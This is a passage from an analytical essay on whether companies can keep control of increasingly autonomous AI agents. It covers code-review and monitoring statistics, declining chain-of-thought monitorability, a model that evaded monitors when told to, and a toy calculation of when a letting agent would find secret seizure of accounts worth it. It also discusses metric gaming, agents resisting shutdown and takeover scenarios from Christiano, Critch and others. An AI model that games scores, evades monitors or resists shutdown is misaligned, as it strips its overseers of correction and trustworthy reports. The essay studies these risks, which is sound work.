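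Karnofsky believed that, in nearly all modern software, programmers could separate calculating the best action from carrying it out, so even a very intelligent AI could be limited to giving advice. He thought this should be the default assumption about how advanced AI would work.

Readers of his essay tried to explain the difference between the two without using either word. In the discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, one participant suggested that a tool works out its answer separately from how it presents it. Such a rent calculator finds the best rent and then shows it plainly. A calculator that chose its wording to make the clerk accept the rent would be acting on the clerk, even though it produced only text.

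Branwen replied that tools would come under pressure to become agents for two reasons, the first of which is economic. If a human check takes up half the time of each decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed of the process. Removing the person can be worth more than any further improvement to the software. Branwen saw this happen in chess played by teams of people and programs. At first people chose most of the moves, but by around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

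The second reason is that acting helps a system learn. An AI that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run or how long to think about a question will often answer better than one that takes what it is given. Branwen also argued that an agent can always behave like a tool by only reporting, so with enough experience it should never perform worse than a tool. This argument is about ability, and an employer might still prefer a less able system that it could trust.

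Stuart Armstrong raised another possibility in *Tools want to become agents*. If somebody asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available, the best plan could be to let the AI itself act, because it may be the most capable resource its owner has.

Developers have since moved a long way toward building agents, as Branwen expected. According to Aguirre's earlier essay, the major companies informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". *Is human control over AI even possible?*, a personal essay from 2026, describes OpenClaw, free software that lets anyone set up agents to carry out tasks across the internet unsupervised. RISE discussed an experiment in which a group of agents worked for two weeks with minimal human involvement. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It*, says companies build agents because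 users want them and they make business sense.

Karnofsky's default picture has not held, and the premise that companies will give AI real authority looks much stronger than it did in 2012. The same developments give less support to the premise that companies cannot take this authority back, because a business that can halt its agent and undo the past week's work still controls it.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a more serious case. Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, argued in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that it followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences he saw were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely. OpenAI owned the agents throughout, so the break-in shows that owning agents guarantees little about what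 they do.

Many kinds of system fall between Karnofsky's tools and a machine that pursues one goal by every possible means. Grace described AI that tries to make Walmart profitable as a competent employee would, by planning and forecasting, without seeking new routes to profit such as manipulating everybody's brains. She thought the market might favour such systems, because employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. Users would then get most of the benefit of an agent, with fewer nasty surprises.

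Keeping people in charge of every action would not guarantee control either. Branwen warned that the more people trust a tool, the less they check its answers, like drivers who follow directions without looking at the road. The landlord's scoring program is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, but if a clerk accepts every score, the scores determine the decision. Aguirre still wants a return to tools, though he does not expect companies to choose them. He proposed legal caps on computing power and strict liability for AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

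### Companies and states as things people already control

The best reason to expect companies to keep control is that people already control things more capable than any individual. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, has said there are few examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. Bowkis (2025) replied in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?* that people control nation states and large corporations. These combine the skills and knowledge of thousands of people and can do enormous damage, but they have mostly, if imperfectly, acted to humanity's benefit.

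Bowkis cautioned that a few individuals can restrain a state or a corporation only by getting a similarly powerful body to reward or punish it, for example through sanctions against a state or European Union legislation against a social media company. He concluded that people might control advanced AI by setting equally capable systems against each other. In one proposal, called debate, two AI models argue opposite sides before a human judge. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than getting the judge to believe one. Bowkis admitted that people may not be able to judge a debate between two very powerful systems.

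Grace tested the case for AI risk by rewriting the usual argument with corporations in place of AI. In her version, corporations have goals that differ from humanity's and are far more capable than any one person, so they should take control of the future and ruin it. But although corporations cause real problems, she wrote, "we do not generally consider such issues existentially deadly". Because the same reasoning predicts a catastrophe from corporations as well as from AI, it must be missing something.

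Chiang's comparison is also an argument against those who use it to frighten people. If a corporation is already a kind of superintelligence with the wrong goals, humanity has lived with superintelligence for centuries. Russell would answer that the fossil fuel industry shows how badly this can go. But despite climate change, people can still pass laws, sue companies and elect different governments.

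Grace anticipated the most common reply, that corporations are made of people, who can partly restrain them. She accepted that this might be the missing piece, but asked those who argue for AI risk to state it. It can be stated fairly precisely. A landlord that decides to evict tenants illegally needs clerks to write the notices, a lawyer to approve them and bailiffs to change the locks. Any of these people can refuse, tell a journalist or resign, as Coxon did at Anthropic. They also live in the same city as the tenants and would suffer from many of the disasters their employer might cause. If the landlord replaces them all with copies of one AI model to save their wages, these checks disappear. A flaw that leads one copy to write the illegal notice may well lead another to approve it.

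People do not always refuse harmful orders, and companies staffed entirely by people have done great harm. Developers might also train AI to refuse such orders. Reason argued that AI models must be programmed to behave ethically so that they respect people's liberty. An agent that would not write an illegal eviction notice could protect tenants better than a frightened clerk, but the landlord would have less control over it. People who worry about corporate power and people who worry about loss of control both have reason to want AI that sometimes disobeys a company, as long as somebody accountable can still correct it.

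A second reply is that Bowkis's method would fail if one AI system became far more capable than all others, because no similarly powerful body would be left to restrain it. States restrain other states, and governments restrain companies, partly because none is vastly more capable than all the rest. *Precedents for the unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for AI, argues that a much smarter and better organised newcomer usually reshapes its surroundings to suit itself, and that formal checks then become practically irrelevant.

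If many systems of similar ability developed together, the comparison with companies and states would be much more encouraging. The landlord could hire a second agent from a different developer to audit the first, as companies hire outside accountants. Someone would still have to decide which agent to believe when the two disagreed, and deciding well depends on whether people's ability to check AI is keeping up with what AI can do.

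## Why oversight may fail as systems become more capable

The objection to the corporate-power view depends on the predictions that developers will be unable to oversee future AI systems and that systems nobody oversees may act against their owners' wishes. Software companies offer the best evidence about oversight so far, because AI already writes much of their code and their usual way of checking code leaves records. A programmer proposes a change to a program by submitting a *pull request*, which a colleague normally reads before the change is added. The colleague can comment on it, approve it or send it back.

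### How checking falls behind

Suppose the landlord with forty thousand flats runs its lettings on its own software, and an AI agent makes 100 changes to it each month. The landlord's technical staff can check all of them. Over the next year the agent's output grows eightfold, to 800 changes a month, while better tools and a new recruit raise the number the staff can check by a quarter, to 125. They can then check about 16 per cent of the changes. If both trends continued for another year, they could check between 2 and 3 per cent.

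How much this matters depends on how often the agent repeats a mistake. If it makes the same one in every tenth change, the staff will see it about a dozen times a month and can stop it. But a single change that quietly halts the return of deposits has an 84 per cent chance of going through unread. The staff can improve these odds by reading changes that affect money or evictions first, but only if they can tell which changes are dangerous before reading them.

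The landlord could also have a second AI system review the 675 changes the staff never reach. If 8 of the 800 changes are harmful and the AI reviewer catches 90% of the harmful ones it reads, the number that get through would fall from nearly seven a month to fewer than one. But the landlord would then depend on the reviewer catching 90%. If the staff spent 100 of their monthly checks rereading changes the reviewer had approved, they would expect to find a harmful one about once every ten months.

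They could learn faster by planting faults and counting how many the reviewer catches. But this tests the reviewer only on the kinds of fault someone thought to plant, and it may not reveal a flaw that the reviewer shares with the agent.

People can also read a change without understanding it. A rent policy may look sensible and still leave flats empty three years later, and judging it may take as much skill as devising it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argued that the volume of AI output could overwhelm reviewers long before any of it is too difficult for experts. They collected remarks from AI developers. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

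Relying on AI may also make people worse at checking it. Bodkin and colleagues cited randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin with developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. On average, they did not save much time. The assumption that the landlord's staff could check a quarter more after a year may therefore be generous.

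Even a flawless review of an agent's actions can't prevent harm if it happens after the agent has acted. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The company analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month, or over 370 a second. People could not approve these one at a time, so an automated monitor examines every action before the agent carries it out. It blocked about 21,000 decisions that month, or roughly one in 47,000.

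Another system checks the agents' past actions and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 of the most urgent reach a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged transcripts at one or two in every thousand, so people see no more than about one transcript in a million this way. Few employers have ever examined every action of their human staff, so in that respect Anthropic's agents are watched unusually closely. But these figures don't measure how well the monitoring works, because a monitor would block very little either if the agents nearly always behaved well or if it missed most of what they did wrong.

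An overseer who cannot watch everything relies on tests, which lose their value if the system can distinguish them from real work. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software deliberately written to recognise an emissions test and reduce pollution only while the test lasted. An AI system could learn similar behaviour by accident if its training rewarded good conduct mainly in situations that look like tests. For example, an AI letting agent that mistreated only real tenants would pass any inspection that used made-up ones.

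### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a real mid-sized software firm that went through a change much like the landlord's. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests each engineer completed. The firm put no limit on spending for commercial AI coding tools. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and compared those changes with the output of colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months, to account for anything that affected everyone.

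The firm reached its goal in the tenth month. The researchers cautiously estimated that AI had multiplied each user's output by about 1.5 and that company-wide trends accounted for the rest of the increase. By the end, the firm labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as the work of AI.

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. Human reviews also became more cursory. The share of pull requests that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39 to about 21 per cent, while reviewers continued to approve about half without comment.

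The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the change. People at this firm seem to have kept doing the same amount of careful reading while the amount of work tripled. The landlord's staff in the imaginary case did much the same, though their firm's output grew faster.

Yet He and colleagues found no sign that the firm's software had suffered. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Soon after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. Human reviewers also didn't simply approve AI's work without scrutiny. Compared with other changes by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to get from a first human review into the program.

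He and colleagues took these results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Their measures cover short periods and miss defects that nobody has noticed, and the firm may have applied its AI label mainly to safer changes. They also studied only one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about AI.

The firm still sent work around its human reviewers when they fell behind, as the objection expects companies to do, but it kept the ability to undo changes. The researchers estimate that each developer submitted about 1.4 times as many reversals as before, though developers' pull requests overall rose faster, to about 1.8 times the earlier number. The firm's staff lost some of their knowledge of what was in the program, which weakened oversight, but the firm was still far from being unable to correct or stop the AI.

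### Reviewers elsewhere

Bodkin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in public code from 224 organisations that publish AI software, comparing the first quarter of 2024 with the period from late 2025 to June 2026. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36 per cent of their earlier rate where the researchers could detect AI use, and to 46 per cent where they could not. AI had probably written some of the code in the second group too, since much AI use leaves no trace.

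The fall coincided with a 183 per cent increase in the code submitted by the median regular contributor. Together, these figures suggest that reviewers were writing at least as many comments as before but spreading them over nearly three times as much code. Humans still formally reviewed about 80 per cent of changes without detectable AI. Human review declined most for accounts that submit changes in bulk by automation, from about half of their changes in early 2024 to less than 30 per cent later, though the drop was smaller among projects that stayed active throughout.

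Other research also gives a mixed picture of how closely people review AI's work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes one study in which many AI-written pull requests received no review. It also describes an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review with AI-written code than with human-written code.

AI review has not clearly eased the burden on human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which developers said that AI review improved quality and speed. But those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume and pace of review. At least one company, StrongDM, has given up human review on principle. Its instructions to its agents include the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans".

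A shortage of reviewers weakens oversight only if work goes ahead without them. If a company lets no change take effect until somebody has understood it, the shortage slows its AI down but the company stays in control. The Decoder reported that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This is partly good news, since it means that people's approval still matters. But the bottleneck is also expensive, and the more the AI could produce without review, the more tempted a company will be to remove it.

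Bodkin and colleagues proposed a way to resist that temptation. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research or engineering at an AI company and ask the people responsible to explain it without an AI's help. If they could not, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they could. The auditors would not need to examine every project. If the staff failed to understand a quarter of their projects, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If they failed to understand only one project in twenty, the same chance would require 90 audits.

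Nobody has yet tried these audits at a leading AI company. They would also address only part of the problem, because staff would not have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, which no one in the industry can fully do. But the audits suggest that companies could measure and stop the decline of human understanding if they chose to, or if a law required it.

### How fast AI's abilities are growing

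METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures their ability by *time horizon*, the length of task a system can complete half the time. Length here means how long the task would take a skilled person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that one of the company's models, Claude Mythos Preview, could work for "at least" 16 hours, and says that the length of task AI can manage doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold in a year. This matches the growth in the landlord's example, although an agent that can do a task eight times as long does not necessarily produce eight times as much for people to check.

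Longer tasks also make oversight harder because a person who sees only the finished result of two days' work has many more decisions to reconstruct than one who checks after ten minutes. But a system that fails half the time at such tasks still needs somebody to catch its failures, so an employer has good reason to keep that person. METR described Mythos Preview as being "at the upper end" of what it could measure without new tasks, so the time horizon gives little indication of how far the best systems have gone beyond that range.

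Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced an index intended to measure how much of the company's own research AI carries out. The index is based on a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude, Anthropic's AI system, "led" 26 per cent of the measured work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. AI at least collaborated in more than 90 per cent of the work and was fully autonomous in none of it.

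This rise is very fast, but it is a rise in delegation, and people can delegate most of a job without losing control if they check the results. However, Bodkin and colleagues pointed out that a supervisor can meet Anthropic's definition by approving work without understanding it. The index could therefore keep rising in the same way whether or not oversight was sound. Business Today also noted the risk, which Anthropic acknowledged, of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

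Outsiders have found it hard to check such claims. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automating AI research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey, and METR thought the survey's sample and questions provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research, and so increase the danger, well before it could do all of the research alone.

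METR later got much closer access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers saw confidential evidence at Anthropic and were free to publish their broadest conclusions about risk. But the company removed most of the evidence they found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Even the people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways, so readers have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

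Company secrecy limits what the public can learn about whether a company can still oversee its AI. This resembles a familiar concern about corporate power. Brennan and colleagues complained that tenants and workers cannot see how the systems used on them reach their results.

### Reasoning that people can no longer read

For some years, developers have had an unusually convenient way to oversee AI models. Many models write out intermediate steps in ordinary language before they answer. This text, called a *chain of thought*, is not a complete record of how a model reaches its answer, but it can reveal a bad plan before the model carries it out, and an automated monitor can search it for signs of trouble.

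A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, is becoming less useful for oversight. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September, acknowledged that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quoted a more technical OpenAI document, which called the decrease in monitorability "substantial". OpenAI also reported that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers instructed it to.

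A system can become harder to monitor even as its behaviour improves. OpenAI found Astra better than its predecessor at respecting security boundaries and staying within the scope of its authority. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did.

The two findings are hard to separate, though. If the flags depended even partly on the model's written reasoning, a model that wrote less incriminating reasoning would be flagged less often without behaving any better. OpenAI's other tests make it unlikely that this explains the whole improvement, but most of the evidence comes from the company that sells the model. OpenAI concluded that developers need auditing methods that do not rely on the chain of thought.

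Some outside experts worried more about what other companies would do. Astra uses *looped Transformers*, a design in which information passes repeatedly through the same parts of the model before it produces any text. According to Fortune (2026), several AI safety experts feared that OpenAI's use of this design would make it normal, and that rivals would extend it until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who once worked on governance at OpenAI, said that even if OpenAI went no further, "others might". He wanted the company to lead the industry towards a common standard for readable reasoning.

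Oversight could weaken in this way even if AI never became too clever for anyone to oversee. A developer that gives up readable reasoning for a more efficient model is making a commercial choice, and developers could more easily refuse to make it if a standard bound them all.

### Whether an unchecked system would do harm

A change that nobody reviews may still be a good one, so weaker oversight alone is not enough reason to expect a system to act against its owner's wishes.

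Some of the reasons oversight may fail are ordinary. Bodkin and colleagues listed known faults of AI systems that a careless reviewer could miss, including unfinished work, cheating on tests, destructive actions and attempts to get around controls. Many of these are cases of *reward hacking*, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its developer wanted. A person may also have described the task badly, so that the AI does the wrong thing by following the instructions. None of these problems requires an AI to want power, and they are enough to show that a system nobody oversees *may* act against its deployer's wishes.

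But when a landlord's AI agent cheats on a test, the software is usually faulty, and the landlord can repair it once somebody notices. The agent would be much more dangerous if it tried to prevent the repair. Carlsmith, who argued that an AI would need a reason to attempt a takeover, grouped the requirements for such behaviour under agency, motivation and incentives in another essay.

*Agency* means that the system can make plans, that its plans determine what it does, and that it sticks to them long enough to carry them out. It must also consider a plan that involves seizing power. *Motivation* means that it cares about achieving some outcome in the world over a period long enough for power to be useful. Bales's trading system doesn't meet this condition because it only advises on one trade within the next minute.

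Carlsmith thought developers were likely to build systems that met these requirements, or came close, because useful agents need most of the same qualities. He was much less sure about the systems' incentives to seek power. Seeking power is rational for an AI only if it is better, by the AI's own standards, than the best alternative. That depends on how satisfied the AI is with its ordinary work, how much it wants the power, how strongly it objects to what it would have to do to get it, and how bad failure would be. He compared this to an employee deciding whether to steal ten million dollars from her company. She might like the money, but she might also like her job, dislike lying and fear the police.

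Suppose the letting agent values its honest work at 60 points. Taking secret control of the landlord's accounts would be worth 100 points, minus 10 because its training has made it averse to lying. If it tries and fails, the landlord replaces it and it gets zero points. With an even chance of success, the secret plan is worth 45 points on average, so the agent keeps working honestly. The plan becomes better than honest work once the chance of success exceeds two-thirds.

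In this example, the landlord's staff may keep the agent's chance of success at 20 per cent if they understand every change, but they may not if they read only one in six. Weak oversight can make an existing desire worth acting on, even though it gives the agent no new desires. If training had made the agent's aversion to lying worth 50 points instead of 10, the secret plan would be the worse choice even if it were certain to succeed.

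Carlsmith distinguished between shaping what an AI wants and limiting what it can do. He argued that people usually rely on both in dealing with one another. For example, parents teach their children that stealing is wrong, but banks still lock their vaults. On this view, the landlord's agent and system of checks can both be imperfect, as long as each makes up for some of the other's weaknesses.

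In Carlsmith's account, the traditional argument for AI takeover assumes an AI so powerful that it could easily take over in many ways. The risk of failure would do little to deter such an AI, and if it objected to one method, it could use another. Carlsmith found it "worryingly plausible" that a superintelligent agent would have this much power, especially if AI improved quickly, but he thought people might well be able to prevent this. He was less hopeful about avoiding a broader condition in which people keep their power only because AI systems do not choose to take it and efforts to restrain them succeed.

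Several researchers have tried to prove a more ambitious form of the argument mathematically, by showing that AI agents with many different goals would seek power. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Vanderbilt University philosopher David Thorstad (2024) separated three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents would therefore pursue some power, and that many would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its power. The argument that AI threatens humanity with extinction or subjugation requires the third claim, but Thorstad found that the theorems mostly support something weaker.

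He said he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. The money would help him with many of his goals, but he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Likewise, proving that an AI would find power useful does not show that it would care about nothing else.

One of the theorems Thorstad examined comes from Turner and colleagues. They assumed an agent that tries to maximise a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a score to outcomes, and proved that any desirable reward function can be transformed into many undesirable ones. Thorstad objected that the theorem assumes almost nothing about the people who design AI. Designers don't choose reward functions at random, and the theorem cannot show how often they will fail when they try to choose a good one.

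In a model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, a superintelligent agent divides its resources among the regions of an imaginary universe and has no reason to spare a region it is indifferent to. The conclusion depends on that indifference, and Thorstad asked for an argument that real systems would be so deficient in moral understanding or motivation. He noted that AI systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements. Russell's reply to Brooks, that a machine may understand the trouble it causes without caring about it, shows that understanding is not enough, but it doesn't settle whether developers can train a system to care.

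Thorstad also complained that the theorems describe agents clever enough to defeat humanity, yet represent them with simple forms of learning that most psychologists think are inadequate even for describing people. Some of the threats in these models have easy technical fixes, so a proof that such agents could be dangerous is less alarming.

These criticisms weaken the case for a deliberate takeover of the world, but they do not show that an AI system will behave well when nobody is checking. Carlsmith and Thorstad agree on the most important point, that the usefulness of power is not enough to predict that an AI will seize it. Carlsmith's conditions set out what else an argument would have to show, and he found the part about incentives least secure.

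A company could also lose control of its AI without a catastrophe on the scale that Thorstad had in mind. He acknowledged that some of the theorems concern agents that keep their options open and avoid being shut down, which falls well short of seeking world domination. An agent that prevented its own shutdown would still be a serious problem for the landlord, who would lose one of their main powers over it, even if its only goal were to keep letting flats. Whether a real agent would do this depends on how its developer trains it and on what the agent could gain, and the companies that build such agents hold most of the evidence on both.

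## How a firm run by AI could drift from its owners

The objection to the corporate-power view also depends on companies giving real authority to AI systems they cannot oversee. In an AI-run firm, AI systems make most operating and management decisions while people remain the legal owners. Such a firm may *drift*, meaning that its conduct gradually departs from what the owners want without any single act of rebellion. Owners have long had this problem with human managers.

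### Owners and managers before AI

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means studied the 200 largest American companies outside finance. They judged that managers controlled 44 per cent of these companies, because the shares were spread among so many people that no owner had enough votes to direct the company. They called this the separation of ownership and control. Shareholders still had a right to the profits, but managers decided how to make them.

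Economists now treat this as a case of the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and knows more than you, to serve your interests. In a 1976 paper, Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided the cost of the problem into what owners spend on monitoring a manager, what the manager spends on showing he can be trusted, and the loss that remains despite both. The owners of a landlord company might pay auditors and give the chief executive shares so that he gains when they do, but he might still use company money to buy himself a jet.

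Hiring managers to run companies works well enough that millions of people entrust their savings to managers they will never meet. Managers want good references and fear prison, and a rival may buy a badly run company and dismiss them. An AI agent has no career to protect, and no court can imprison it. But its developer can test it in thousands of invented situations before anyone relies on it, and retrain it if it fails, which no employer can do with a chief executive. The human case therefore shows that owners can lose control of a firm to those who run it, but not whether AI would make this more likely.

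### How a landlord could end up owning in name only

Suppose the landlord with forty thousand flats first lets its agent schedule repairs. Repairs get faster and cheaper, so the next year the agent also sets rents, and the year after that it chooses contractors and negotiates with the bank. The managers who used to do this work leave, and the company does not replace them. After five years, hardly anyone at the company can do the work or recognise when the agent is doing it badly.

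By then the directors learn about the business mainly from the agent, which writes the monthly report, chooses the figures and explains any surprises. When a human manager writes the report, a director who doubts it can call the head of repairs, but at the AI-run landlord the head of repairs is another copy of the agent.

The directors cannot visit forty thousand flats, so they judge the agent by indirect measures such as occupancy and the number of complaints. These measures are useful as long as the agent improves them by running the flats well. But it could reduce complaints by making the complaint form harder to find, or raise occupancy by accepting tenants who will stop paying after the report is due.

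A careful landlord could send surveyors to a sample of flats and keep a human letting team in reserve. This costs money, so a rival that does neither can charge less or pay its investors more. The pressure to skip such safeguards varies between businesses. A bank lending against the flats may insist on surveys, so every landlord that borrows has to pay for them. A trading firm, however, may lose a trade if it pauses to check its software.

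Eventually the directors may still hold all their legal powers but be unable to use them. If they switched the agent off, the firm could not keep running, because no staff would be left to take over. If they gave it new orders, they would have to rely on its own reports to know whether it had obeyed.

This outcome requires the landlord to give up nearly every independent source of information. Surveyors who answer only to the directors would find missing repairs, and a tenants' union would probably tell the directors sooner. Drift is therefore easier to prevent at a company that owns buildings than at one that sells advice or software, where outsiders have less to inspect.

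### When gaming the score pays

Suppose the agent has 10 units of effort to spend each month. A unit of real work, such as mending a boiler, adds 1 to the true value of the business and 1 to the score the directors use to judge the agent. A unit of gaming, such as hiding the complaint form, adds only to the score.

If gaming adds 0.5 to the score per unit, the agent does better with real work, because ten units of real work score 10 and ten units of gaming score 5. The directors get honest work without having done anything to ensure it. If the agent finds better tricks and gaming adds 1.5 per unit, it scores highest by only gaming. The directors then see their best month ever, with a score of 15, while the true value falls to 0.

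The example assumes that the agent pursues the score. Directors may judge an agent by a score, but what it pursues depends on its training. An agent that cared about the tenants and the business would keep repairing boilers even if it could get a higher score by gaming the measure.

The example also assumes that the agent gets better at gaming but not at real work. If a unit of real work added 2 to both value and score, it would again raise the score more than gaming, which adds 1.5. Greater ability causes drift only when an agent's gaming improves faster than its real work.

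A real agent would also run out of easy ways to game the score. If the first 4 units of gaming add 1.5 each and any further ones add 0.5, the agent does best by gaming with 4 units and working with 6. Its score then rises by a fifth, to 12, while the true value falls by two-fifths, to 6. Tenants still get most of their repairs, so nothing looks wrong.

Checking can change the agent's choice. Suppose surveyors detect a share *p* of the gaming and strike it from the score. In the simple case, where gaming adds 1.5 per unit, this cuts its average value to 1.5 × (1 − *p*), so honest work scores higher once the surveyors catch more than a third of the gaming. If gaming added 5 per unit, they would have to catch more than four-fifths. An added penalty for cheating would lower both thresholds. The landlord is in most danger if the agent gets better at gaming while the landlord gets worse at detecting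 it. The growing shortage of human reviewers at software companies suggests that the ability to check might decline.

### Christiano, Critch and Kulveit on the wider economy

Paul Christiano described drift across a whole society in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning would make people much better at getting what they can measure. For example, it is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to increase somebody's wealth on paper than their effective control over resources.

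Christiano expected corporations to deliver value as measured by profit. Eventually this would mostly mean manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors would "own" shares in increasingly profitable companies, but when investors tried to use their profits to affect the world, their advisers would manipulate them into thinking they had succeeded. For a while people would improve the measures and ban abuses, but eventually the system would become too complex for them to correct through their own reasoning.

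He did not think this decline would be obvious, because people really would get richer for a while and the forces taking control from them would look much like corporate lobbying or ordinary principal-agent problems. Well-informed people could reasonably disagree about whether the aims of AI systems were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

Christiano also described a more violent possibility, in which training produces systems that seek influence. Such a system would perform well in training because doing so would gain it influence, so its developer might not be able to tell it from an honest one. It would stay useful until it could gain more by stopping, and then an automated corporation might "just take the money and run". This would be a revolt rather than drift, but Christiano thought there was no sharp boundary between the two. He thought such systems could plausibly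 arise by default, but said he did not know how often.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) described ways AI could lead to human extinction without any single person or machine being the cause. In one story, companies adopt software that recommends management decisions, then let it make them. Firms that automate less fall behind. The most automated firms, in industries such as construction and utilities, trade increasingly with each other until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. The web uses up resources that people need to live, and by the time people agree that this must stop, they depend on the web too heavily to shut it down.

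Christiano pointed out to Critch that a firm that served its shareholders faithfully could be just as automated and join the same trades. He asked at what point such a firm would use its resources against its shareholders, since they need air and water too. Critch emphasised competition, which affects every firm no matter who or what runs it, so an owner who ordered one firm to slow down would lose business to another. But owners whose firms still obeyed them could support a law that slowed all firms equally. The production web is therefore much more dangerous if the firms in it have already drifted from their owners.

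Christiano wrote a similar story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, in which society handles AI more competently than he expected but the outcome is still worse than he expected. He did not offer it as his forecast, and placed it at about the tenth to twentieth percentile of his expectations in each respect.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument beyond companies to governments and culture. It argues that institutions have served people reasonably well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI can take over these roles, a government that gets most of its revenue from automated firms will have less reason to listen to voters. This can happen even if no AI system seeks power or deceives its owner.

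The three accounts differ over who loses and when. In Christiano's, shareholders lose along with everyone else because their firms no longer serve them. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, workers and voters could lose their influence while shareholders prospered for years, which is close to what Brennan and colleagues fear from corporate power. Shareholders would be in danger later, because their property has value only while courts and police enforce their claims to it, and those institutions would also depend less on shareholders.

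The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios all assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption may not hold, because advanced chips and data centres depend on a well-functioning economy, and firms that mislead their investors may struggle to raise the money for them. A series of failures at AI-run firms could halt AI's improvement long before people became powerless.

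### What happened when AI ran real shops

Developers have begun to let AI run small businesses, though none of these resembles Critch's production web. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems by having them run businesses, set up a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for Project Vend. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. An agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shelves.

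Anthropic reported that the shop lost money. Claudius ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to send money to an account that did not exist. An employee questioned the 25 per cent staff discount because nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

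For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs used newer models, provided better tools and put an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash in charge of Claudius. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), but the chief executive may have contributed little to the improvement. It cut discounts by about 80 per cent but tripled refunds, and it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It helped more to require Claudius to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

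Seymour Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Both were ready to agree to a contract fixing the future price of onions, a type of contract American law has banned since 1958, until an employee told them it was illegal. People still checked every purchase, and they stepped in when Claudius announced that a member of staff had been elected the real chief executive.

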